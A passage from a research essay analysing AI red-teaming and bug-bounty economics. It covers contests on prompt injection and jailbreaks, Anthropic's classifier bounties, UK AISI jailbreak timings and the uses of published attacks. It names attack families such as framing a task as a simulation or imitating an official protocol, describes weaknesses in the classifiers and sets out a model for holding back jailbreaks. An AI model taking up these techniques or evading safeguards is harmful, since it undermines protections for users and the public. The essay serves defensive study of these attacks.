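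An earlier project by Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, roughly shows how the costs divide. Pedhapati used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a working attack on an outdated version of the Chrome browser's code. The model cost $2,283 to run and needed about 20 hours of expert help to get out of dead ends. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* puts the total at about $6,283, which implies $4,000 for the expert's time, or nearly two-thirds. For comparison, one of Google's reward schemes pays $10,000 for attacks of this general kind.

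The machine's share of such costs is falling quickly. The security company Xint set seven publicly available models to look for one serious flaw in Chrome's code that had not been in their training data. *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September, when the best model took 13 minutes. Other flaws may not have become cheaper to find at the same rate, since this result covers only one flaw and comes from a company that sells automated flaw-finding. Still, a few months of progress in AI made it possible to find this flaw without an expert or a much larger budget.

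Cheaper attempts also make broad searches profitable. In a simulation, Anthropic had two AI agents search 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 to a thief. One of the models, GPT-5, did this for $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, for a profit of only $218. At a tenth of the cost, the profit would have been more than $3,300 with no increase in skill.

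Most people who use these tools to hunt for bounties will not be as careful as the Hacktron team. After a flood of AI-generated reports, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A company that pays only for valid reports avoids paying for failed searches, but its staff still have to read the bad reports. If a company receives 100 reports a month, 30 of them valid, and each takes an hour to check, it spends a little over three hours per valid report. If AI tools then add 900 reports, of which 2 per cent are valid, the company gains 18 valid reports but spends 50 hours of checking for each one.

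A private scheme keeps out most of these reports by admitting only people the company invites. This makes the group smaller and probably less varied, so Maillart and colleagues expected private schemes to face more difficulties than public ones.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in the main products now earn up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can earn up to $100,000, as before, or $172,000 with bonuses. When OpenAI launched its bounty, the maximum was $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. OpenAI also agreed to top up rewards from the 30 days before the announcement, but the Hacktron team missed that window by about a month.

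OpenAI pays more for a clear report with a reliable demonstration, which makes sense when reports take a lot of work to check. It will also run short campaigns with extra money for people who test new features, much as Maillart and colleagues recommended after finding that many discoveries came soon after launch. Its new loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to hunters in higher tiers, whereas Maillart and colleagues advised spending on newcomers. Rewarding loyalty could still help if experienced hunters know the products better and send fewer invalid reports. For its next internal security exercise, OpenAI is also bringing in researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, partly for their different approaches to finding weaknesses.

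Higher rewards may attract more people, persuade the same people to work longer or draw in specialists who had better-paid work elsewhere. A company that sees only the reports can't tell which of these happened, and it may not need to as long as it gets valid reports at an acceptable price. It should care, however, if most hunters come to rely on the same two or three AI models, because their lists of easy and hard flaws will become more alike. Ten hunters would then find closer to 13.7 flaws than 24.7 in the 25-flaw example, and rediscovery would rise above the rates that researchers measured in 2017.

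Companies that offer bounties for jailbreaks also can't easily tell which reports are duplicates, because they can't trace a jailbreak to a line of code. If a company pays for every new wording, hunters will profit from sending in variations of a single idea, but if it rejects anything similar to an earlier report, it may reject a new discovery.

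## How unevenly success is spread among human red-teamers

Data on bug bounties can't show whether the most successful hunters are more skilled or just work longer, because nobody recorded their hours. Red-teaming contests log every attempt, which allows a fairer comparison. In the best-documented recent contest, a small group of players made most of the successful attacks, but also most of the failed ones.

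### A contest with 464 players

In the three-week competition in indirect prompt injection run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 players attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that use tools such as email, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a graphical interface. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The player controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and uses it to try to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

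In most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and keep the user from noticing. A program checked whether the action happened, and an AI judge scored how well the agent's final reply concealed it. Players had more information than most real attackers, since they saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to cause.

Dziemian and colleagues counted exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario only once. That left 271,588 attempts, which produced the 8,648 successes and the 3.2 per cent success rate given earlier. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent).

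### Fifty players with 88 per cent of the successes

The top 50 players account for about 88 per cent of the successes, but also for about 88 per cent of the attempts. The table shows what these shares imply if the same 50 people rank highest in both successes and attempts.

| | Top 50 players | Other 414 players |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 239,000 | 32,600 |
| Successes | 7,610 | 1,040 |
| Attempts per player | 4,780 | 79 |
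| Successes per player | 152 | 2.5 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The average player in the top 50 made about 60 times as many attempts as the average player outside it, and had about 60 times as many successes. Successes would be just as concentrated if all 464 players were equally skilled and differed only in persistence, though Dziemian and colleagues took the concentration as a sign of skill.

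The figures are too rough to rule out a moderate difference in skill. The 50 players with the most successes may not be the 50 with the most attempts, in which case they made less than 88 per cent of the attempts and their success rate was above 3.2 per cent. If they made 80 per cent, for example, their rate would be 3.5 per cent, against 1.9 per cent for everyone else. They would still have made 33 times as many attempts per person, so effort would explain far more of their lead than efficiency.

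Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that a contest's average can understate what good human attackers achieve, because most attacks may come from novices or spammers. Novices who dropped out early can't have lowered this contest's average by much. Even if the top 50 players had made all 8,648 successful attacks and the other 414 had made none, the top 50's success rate would have been only 3.6 per cent. Players who sent many poor attacks could have lowered the average more.

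### How an average can hide skill

Experts may have chosen harder targets. Suppose an ordinary player succeeds 5 per cent of the time on a weak model and 1 per cent on a strong one, and splits their attempts equally between the two, for an average of 3 per cent. An expert who is twice as good on both models will also average 3 per cent if they make seven in eight of their attempts on the strong one.

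The contest's totals limit how much this can explain. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, which would be only 5 per cent of the top 50's total even if they had made all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, received about 19,600. Experts may still have picked harder scenarios, or a few of them may have concentrated on strong models.

A target's difficulty also affects how many attempts people make. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid red-teamers each attacked ten combinations of a system and a task. They made more attempts per task on a model given extra training to resist such attacks than on the original model, but succeeded less often. A red-teamer who attacks hard targets can therefore look persistent but unskilled.

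A good player's success rate may also fall because they carry on after the easy successes are over. Someone who succeeds 100 times in their first 1,000 attempts, then fails in 2,000 more at harder scenarios, finishes with a rate of 3.3 per cent, the same as a newcomer who succeeds once in 30 attempts and leaves. Luck can instead make heavy players look better than they are, because people who happen to succeed early have more reason to stay.

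Success rates could also differ widely among the 50 players, which the group's average would not show. The organisers could detect such differences fairly easily, because luck matters little over thousands of attempts. A player with a true success rate of 3.2 per cent who makes 4,780 independent attempts will usually finish between 2.7 and 3.7 per cent. The range would be wider in practice, because near copies of an attack tend to succeed or fail together. But a player who reached 6 per cent on the same mix of models and scenarios would almost certainly be more efficient than average.

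### Why successes rise in a straight line

Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the total number of successful attacks on each model as attempts accumulated. The totals rose in roughly straight lines instead of flattening like a discovery curve, because they include every success, even slight rewordings of an attack that had already worked.

Total successes can far exceed the number of scenarios broken. About 1,700 of the 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. The published rates cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a pilot round, and players broke all 37, about 45 times each on average. A curve of the number of scenarios broken could not have risen above 37, however long the contest ran. On Claude Opus 4.5, about 60 successes covered 13 scenarios.

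For several models, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that players had found an effective approach and were reusing it. Such reuse makes successes accumulate faster without revealing any new flaws. The scenarios also came in waves, which probably gave players fresh, easy targets partway through. A developer therefore can't use the straight line to estimate how many flaws remain, or conclude from it that players never ran out of new ones.

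### The people behind the broadest attacks

To find attacks that worked widely, Dziemian and colleagues had a program convert each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They grouped attacks with very similar lists and kept the five groups whose attacks had worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes.

| General kind of attack | Scenarios | Models | Attacks in the family | People |
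|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Imitates an official protocol | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Uses layout to make false rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Assigns the model a false set of values | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless material | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Four of the five families each came from one person, a different person each time. The largest family makes up less than 1 per cent of the contest's successes, yet it worked in about half of the scenarios. If its inventor had not taken part, the organisers might have missed it, though the total number of successes would hardly have changed.

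These four people did not necessarily have rare skill, because single discoverers are also common when everyone is equally skilled and the thing to be discovered is rare. Suppose every attempt had the same tiny chance of producing a particular family, so that a contest of this size would lead to one independent discovery of it on average. If anyone found the family, there would be a 58 per cent chance that only one person did. If 50 equally active players found four such families by chance, the finders would be four different people nearly nine times in ten.

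The grouping method also makes single-author groups more likely, because it puts together attacks with similar wording, and one person's variations on a text usually resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's version of the same idea. If two players used the same weakness in very different words, the method could have placed their attacks in separate groups or left one out.

Other players did not find the largest family in more than 250,000 attempts. That would be a fair test of whether its finder can reach attacks that others can't only if the player had been chosen in advance. In a large enough field, somebody will find something that nobody else did, and the organisers will notice that person afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold the contest regularly with new scenarios, which could show whether the same few people keep finding new families.

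### How much luck a single success takes

Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model during the contest, then re-ran a sample of 2,679 successful ones unchanged. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these worked again on the same model, and the rest failed.

Half may sound low, but it is far above what pure luck would produce. If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, only about one in 200 of the successful attacks would have worked a second time. The actual result was about 100 times higher, though it rests on only 44 attacks. In general, if p is the chance that a given attack works and p varies between attacks, the expected success rate on a re-run is

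(average of p²) / (average of p).

The Opus figures would fit a simple case in which 1 per cent of attempts use an attack that works half the time and the other 99 per cent have no chance. A player would then need skill or many attempts to find a good attack. Someone who finds only one has a 50 per cent chance of seeing it fail on the first try and perhaps discarding it. For someone who finds four and tries each once, the chance that all of them fail is 6 per cent.

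For comparison, when Hughes and colleagues retried successful prompts found by random variation, only about 20 per cent worked again. The models and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that people's successful attacks depend less on luck than those found by random search.

### Experiments and contests that compare individuals

An older experiment gives stronger evidence that people differ in efficiency. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to draw harmful replies from Anthropic's early models. They assigned the models at random, so workers couldn't pick easy ones. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks, about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which encouraged volume. Some used a template and changed only a word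 or two each time.

Ganguli and colleagues then estimated how effective each worker was, separately from how many attacks they had made. They had an AI model score the most harmful reply in each conversation, and adjusted statistically for the model the worker had faced, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the website that had recruited the worker. They found that some workers were particularly effective. The scores are a rough measure of success, because human reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so the differences between workers may be larger or smaller today.

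In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found successful types of attack, including one based on role-play, that appeared in none of the crowd's 38,961 attempts. More attempts by the same people might therefore not have helped much.

In the contest in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, the median active player solved ten of the 11 challenges. Players who solved at least ten were much more likely to solve the final and hardest challenge, with 73 of 124 doing so compared with 1 of the 93 others. This comparison is partly circular, because the final challenge counts towards the ten.

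The published numbers imply that 123 players solved all ten challenges other than the final, and that 72 of them (59 per cent) also solved the final. Another 94 players missed at least one of those ten challenges. Of these, 47 tried the final and only 2 solved it.

The contest's analysts attribute the gap to skill, but it could partly reflect effort, since a player willing to spend several evenings on the first ten challenges will probably also spend longer on the last. The only measure of effort is the number of times players launched a challenge. Players could send any number of prompts after each launch, so the 2,116 launches and 1,772 solutions are a poor guide to how many attempts failed.

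Success was spread much more evenly in this contest than in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The third of players who solved every challenge produced 45 per cent of the solutions. The rules explain much of the difference. Each player could solve a challenge only once, so 50 players could have produced at most 550 solutions, or 31 per cent of the total. Dziemian and colleagues let players score repeatedly in the same scenario, so their top 50 could take a much larger share.

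### What winners did, and whom they copied

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier contest with more than 2,800 participants and over 600,000 prompts. Most of the data can't be used to separate skill from effort, because there is no record of who wrote the 560,161 practice prompts. But the winning teams explained how they worked. The first-placed team spent days on trial and error by hand. The runner-up wrote its own tools and sent 22,000 prompts to one model, equal to about a tenth of the prompts the organisers logged for that model. The third-placed team also called trial and error its main strategy.

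These reports make persistence look important, but they come only from winners, and other teams may have worked just as hard and lost. The ranking also depended on more than finding flaws, because longer prompts lost points. Players had solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, and nobody ever solved the tenth, so teams then spent much of their time shortening attacks that already worked.

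*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger contest, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent. The paper's average success rate of 12.7 per cent is higher because it is based on user sessions instead of attempts. Participants averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes each, but these averages don't show how unevenly the successes were spread. The contest offered separate prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a target, so different participants could lead on different measures.

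OpenAI's o3 was added to the contest late, and Zou and colleagues think this may have raised the measured success rate of attacks on it. By then, players had practised on other models and had attacks ready to reuse, which made them more efficient.

Some of this efficiency comes from using other people's discoveries. In the HackAPrompt contest, the runner-up team noticed the unusual length of a rival's entry on the scoreboard, guessed the technique behind it and had its own version within hours. Working out the method from such a small clue still took some skill.

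Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured copying in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Players protected a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts. They could read every attack on their own account. The 3,244 players made 415,644 attacks on others, and 7.9 per cent succeeded. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week in 10.0 per cent of cases. Players used only 0.03 per cent of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never been used on them.

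In 23.2 per cent of successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker had received the text before first using it. Copying could be more common than this, because the figure counts only near-exact matches, or less common, because some players might have thought of a simple attack anyway. Most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking a lot, so an organiser looking for people who invent attacks can't rely on the scoreboard and has to check who used each attack first.

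## What expert knowledge adds against well-defended models

In the contests described so far, an ordinary attempt often had a few percent chance of succeeding, so persistent attackers were likely to succeed eventually. Against the best-defended models, attackers can make tens of thousands of attempts between serious successes. If some people can find flaws that others can't, that difference should be easiest to see with these models.

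### Anthropic's classifier bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's request, another checks the reply as the model generates it, and either can stop the exchange.

To test it, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. They included academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

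Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. Participants sent in 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

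In many of the best reports, participants exploited weaknesses in the grading system more than weaknesses in the safeguard. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got the model to write very long replies, which scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues later tried a sample of the bounty's prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16 per cent succeeded, probably because participants had changed the questions' meaning. With both classifiers in place, the figure was 0.5 per cent. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a mistake in Anthropic's setup of the system, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it.

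The safeguard was also too strict for real use, since it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that after an estimated 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 messages, four people had got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The questions and participants differed from those in the bounty, so the result doesn't show that the public included better attackers.

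### Four systems and 1.7 million attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties for four Anthropic systems, beginning with a newer version of the two-classifier design. Participants again had to get the system to answer a fixed set of questions, this time eight. The paper counts an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

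| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attempts per high-risk attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| A check of the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The counts of high-risk attacks are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the last system were no stronger than the third, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk attack about 48 per cent of the time, and about 12 per cent of the time even if it were no stronger than the first. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the third system.

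The flaws in the first system illustrate what insight can contribute. Its reply classifier did not have access to the request, so it could miss a reply whose meaning depended on the request. Attackers who understood this could disguise the reply, and others spread a request across harmless material. Anthropic then redesigned the safeguard to evaluate the request and reply together. Rewording a direct request a thousand times would probably not have exposed the same weakness.

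These attacks left the attacker with a less capable model. On a hard multiple-choice science test, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent. Under two attacks of this general kind, it scored 49 and 32.3 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Counting successful attacks misses this difference, although one attack leaves the model much more useful than the other. Part of an expert's advantage may therefore be getting better answers from the jailbroken model.

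The time it took to find each attack is harder to interpret. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours. On the last system, the single high-risk attack took 30 of the estimated 1,736 hours that participants spent in total. As with the contest winners discussed earlier, luck alone could explain why one person succeeded and the rest didn't.

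A footnote gives better evidence of reach. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the third system without finding a jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in it. Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools, but they don't give the hours or the number of attempts. So the experts may have noticed something the bounty participants missed, or made far more attempts.

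### How long the UK's experts take

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, compared several of these times in a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
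| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The newer of the two models released six months apart took about 40 times as long to break, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same ratio. The same team attacked both, so the ratio reflects the difference between the models more than the value of expertise. Even as a comparison of the models it is flawed, because the team broke the older one with an attack that was already public. The ten minutes they spent on the older model measure how fast experts can reuse an existing attack, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to invent it.

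Davies attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate work on safeguards, since a model's general ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This would also explain why getting past a single model's safeguards took an expert for biological misuse but hardly required one for other harmful requests. The company had invested heavily in blocking biological misuse and much less in blocking other requests.

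More recent figures are in the same range. In its system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, OpenAI says that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in six hours of expert work. It succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that its newer model Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra fails to refuse is nearly five times smaller, but because an expert needs only one approach that works, finding one would not necessarily take five times as long.

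An attacker would still gain little from hiring an expert to break weaker safeguards, because breaking them is already cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports tests in which two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, broke for under $300 each, while two others, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, held up.

Expert hours also include a good deal of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team asking a model about a lethal mixture. When it refused to answer, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave a recipe. Participants in Anthropic's last bounty made about 114 attempts per hour, which suggests that scripts sent many of them. "Six hours of expert work" can therefore mean any mixture of human thought and computing time.

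### What the transfer asymmetry measures

Attacks that succeed on strong models tend to work on weak ones, but the reverse is much rarer. Dziemian and colleagues tried their sample of successful prompt injections on every model in the contest. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, the model most vulnerable to transferred attacks, never worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks.

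An asymmetry like this can appear even if all attackers are equally skilled, so it does not by itself show that experts find deeper flaws than everyone else. Suppose attackers try the same large pool of attacks on two models, and 0.5 per cent break the strong model, 8.5 per cent break the weak one and 0.3 per cent break both. Then 60 per cent of the attacks that broke the strong model also break the weak one (0.3 out of 0.5), but only 3.5 per cent of those that broke the weak model also break the strong one (0.3 out of 8.5). The overlap is the same in both calculations, and the percentages differ because far more attacks break the weak model.

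This example uses the success rates for Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest. If the two models failed independently, attacks that broke Opus would work on Gemini about 8.5 per cent of the time, like any other attack. They worked at least 44 per cent of the time, so the models must share weaknesses. Players adapted attacks from one model to another, which may have raised that figure.

None of this shows whether a player came up with a broad attack through reasoning, copying or luck. The contest's logs could help to tell these apart. The organisers could take failed attacks on Opus and try them on weaker models. If the people who broke Opus have unusual insight and weren't just lucky, their failed attacks should do better on those models than other people's failed attacks.

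The asymmetry also has exceptions. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to leading systems. The contest sample included at most nine attacks per model and scenario, and so at most 369 on Qwen3 VL. If the true chance of transfer to Opus were half a per cent, a sample of 369 would show no transfers about 16 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 600 successful attacks on Qwen would have a 95 per cent chance that at least one worked on Opus, assuming they were independent. Easy work on a weak model can therefore substitute for insight into a strong one, provided the chance of transfer isn't zero.

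### Models, subjects and lived experience

"Expert" can mean several things. Members of the Institute's red team know how models and safeguards work, and can use this knowledge on almost any forbidden subject. A chemist or biologist knows the subject itself. Someone who has faced a particular kind of discrimination may recognise it in a reply that looks harmless to others.

Subject knowledge helps an attacker ask for the right thing and tell whether the answer is correct. Sharma and colleagues point out that a typical malicious user couldn't judge a detailed technical reply. Their bounty partly made up for this, because participants learned which of their first answers had passed and could try again. A real attacker without training would have no such help. In the biological tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI likewise used grading criteria that experts had developed. With sustained effort, expert jailbreakers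 got the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, sorted more than 11,000 malicious requests by the technical expertise needed to write them. Requests that needed more expertise had a success rate 12 per cent higher on average. That average is across a varied set of models and may not hold for a system whose classifiers look for technical detail.

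The main evidence on lived experience is a small study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and others look down on. After a short training session, each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a public chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 (63 per cent) successful. Many participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, built a scenario from what older students had said about parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities.

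The participants also improved quickly after their first success, although the researchers had given them templates to adapt. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how much the participants' experience helped. The chatbots weren't well defended against this kind of request either.

Part of the advantage may come from recognising harm that others miss. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If an insider judges 60 of 100 replies harmful and an outsider judges only 30 of the same 100 harmful, the insider's measured success rate is twice as high for the same attacks. This still helps developers, because a flaw that nobody recognises won't get fixed.

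Counting hours doesn't capture how distressing it can be to use this expertise. Participants' distress rose significantly during the task, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The most successful participants may also have the most painful experience to draw on, which limits how long a developer can reasonably ask them to continue.

### How publication turns insight into effort

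Inventing an attack may take rare skill, but using it after publication usually doesn't. Shukla and colleagues tested how far a non-expert could get by letting a program choose among known jailbreaks, an approach that still relies on the skill of the people who invented them. The program succeeded on up to 97 per cent of requests on average across 15 open-weight models.

Once many attacks have been published, breaking a new model becomes more like the repeated attempts described earlier. Suppose 50 attacks are public and each has a 5 per cent chance of working on a new model. If the chances are independent, someone who tries all 50 has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The Institute's ten-minute success on the older model may have happened this way, with experts choosing which published attacks to try.

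Developers can read the same publications, however. Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on attacks that a model had generated from descriptions of known jailbreaks. In automated tests with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of types excluded from the training examples, the model with classifiers refused over 95 per cent, while the same model without them refused 14 per cent. None of the successful reports in the bounty used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models.

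Published attacks therefore don't succeed or fail independently of each other on a well-defended model. If a developer blocks the whole library of 50 attacks, trying all of them is no better than trying one. An attacker then needs a new idea or a variation that the classifiers don't recognise. Publishing attacks lowers the skill needed against models whose developers ignore them, but probably makes skill more valuable against models whose developers respond.

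### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

All these results come from attackers who agreed to share what they found. Someone with a very good jailbreak might prefer to keep it, especially if it may work on a future model that can do more. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a simple model of the choice. Let h be a jailbreak's half-life in months, so that it has a 50 per cent chance of still working after h months. Let τ be the number of months that models take to double in capability, and assume that each doubling adds as much value to a jailbreak as it has today. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

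2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor falls as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work, and the second rises as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait, which is

h / ln 2 − τ,

or about 1.44h − τ. If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has been growing. An attacker gains nothing by waiting if a jailbreak's half-life is two months, but if it is a year, the best wait is 13 months, which almost doubles the expected value. If jailbreaks lasted as long as the secret software vulnerabilities that Ablon and Bogart studied, which had a median life of about five years, the best wait under the formula would be nearly seven years.

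As that last figure shows, the result depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured for private jailbreaks. It may be short for well-defended systems, because developers can replace a safeguard's whole design, as Anthropic did. The model also leaves out attackers who need results now and those who would prefer a guaranteed payment. Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $35,000, which might persuade some people to report a jailbreak they would otherwise keep.

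Withholding finds would make skill look less important than it is, because the missing ones would mostly be the best. The essay adds that some capable people may not be looking yet, because current models can't do anything they want enough to justify the effort. If a bounty program turns up nothing, that may therefore reflect only the efforts of people who thought the reward was worth their time.

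### Experts and novices at equal hours

One objection to this evidence is that expert hours are also effort. A team that breaks a model in seven hours has still searched for seven hours, with whatever computing power it had. Its skill also comes partly from earlier effort. Davies's team had been attacking models for two years by the time of the talk, and had built up tools and a collection of past attacks. If a novice could become as efficient by borrowing those tools for a week, the developer would be paying mainly for software.

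To separate the two, a study would have to give experts and novices the same target, questions, hours, computing budget and access to published attacks. Judges who didn't know who had written each attack would grade the results and group them by the flaw they exploited. Giving half of each group the experts' tools would show how much of the experts' advantage came from the tools. Some novices would also have to continue for many times as long, to see whether they eventually found what the experts had found.

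None of the studies described here made this comparison. Sharma and colleagues had some of the necessary data, since their participants ranged from newcomers to professional red-teamers and the researchers estimated how many hours each person spent. But their main results combine all participants, and a breakdown by experience still would not have controlled for the tools people brought with them.

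Such a study would take many hours on a strong target. If experts make high-risk finds three times as fast as novices, researchers would need about 30 finds in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If novices find one high-risk attack every 1,736 hours, the rate in Anthropic's last bounty, each group would have to search for about 13,000 hours. A shorter study could count how many individual questions each person got the model to answer. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest, so partial successes were common enough to compare people long before anyone found a universal jailbreak.

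## Human red-teamers compared with automated attackers

Spending more on computing pays for more attempts. If it also made automated attackers more skilled, it would change a developer's plans far more. In 2024, human experts still beat the automated attacks then available. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that scored far higher than human participants in one kind of test, although the two were not tested under equal conditions.

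### People against the automated attacks of 2024 and 2025

In a 2024 study by the data company Scale AI, expert red-teamers did better than automated attacks. The experts could spread an attack over several messages, whereas the automated attacks mostly used one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of human judgement from that of longer conversations. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks over several messages among the strategies that people discovered and automated methods did not find unaided. Once people had described the strategy, researchers wrote programs that used it. Programs also find attacks that people miss, such as unnatural-looking inputs calculated from a model's internal numbers.

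*The Attacker Moves Second* describes a contest in which more than 500 people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none. The fixed attacks couldn't adapt to a defence, so this result doesn't show how people compare with automated search. The paper also reports automated searches tuned to each defence. These succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although most of the defences' inventors had reported rates near zero. Testing a defence therefore requires attacks that a person or a program has adapted to it.

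Those searches still relied on human skill, because the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. In October 2025, they considered people the best source of tailored attacks and thought automated methods were slow and expensive. GCG, an automated attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise a string of 20 word fragments.

For years, algorithms that needed little compute fooled image classifiers far more reliably than any person could, by calculating which small changes to an image would mislead the classifier most. The same approach is unreliable on language models, because text comes in separate words and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

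### People who write programs

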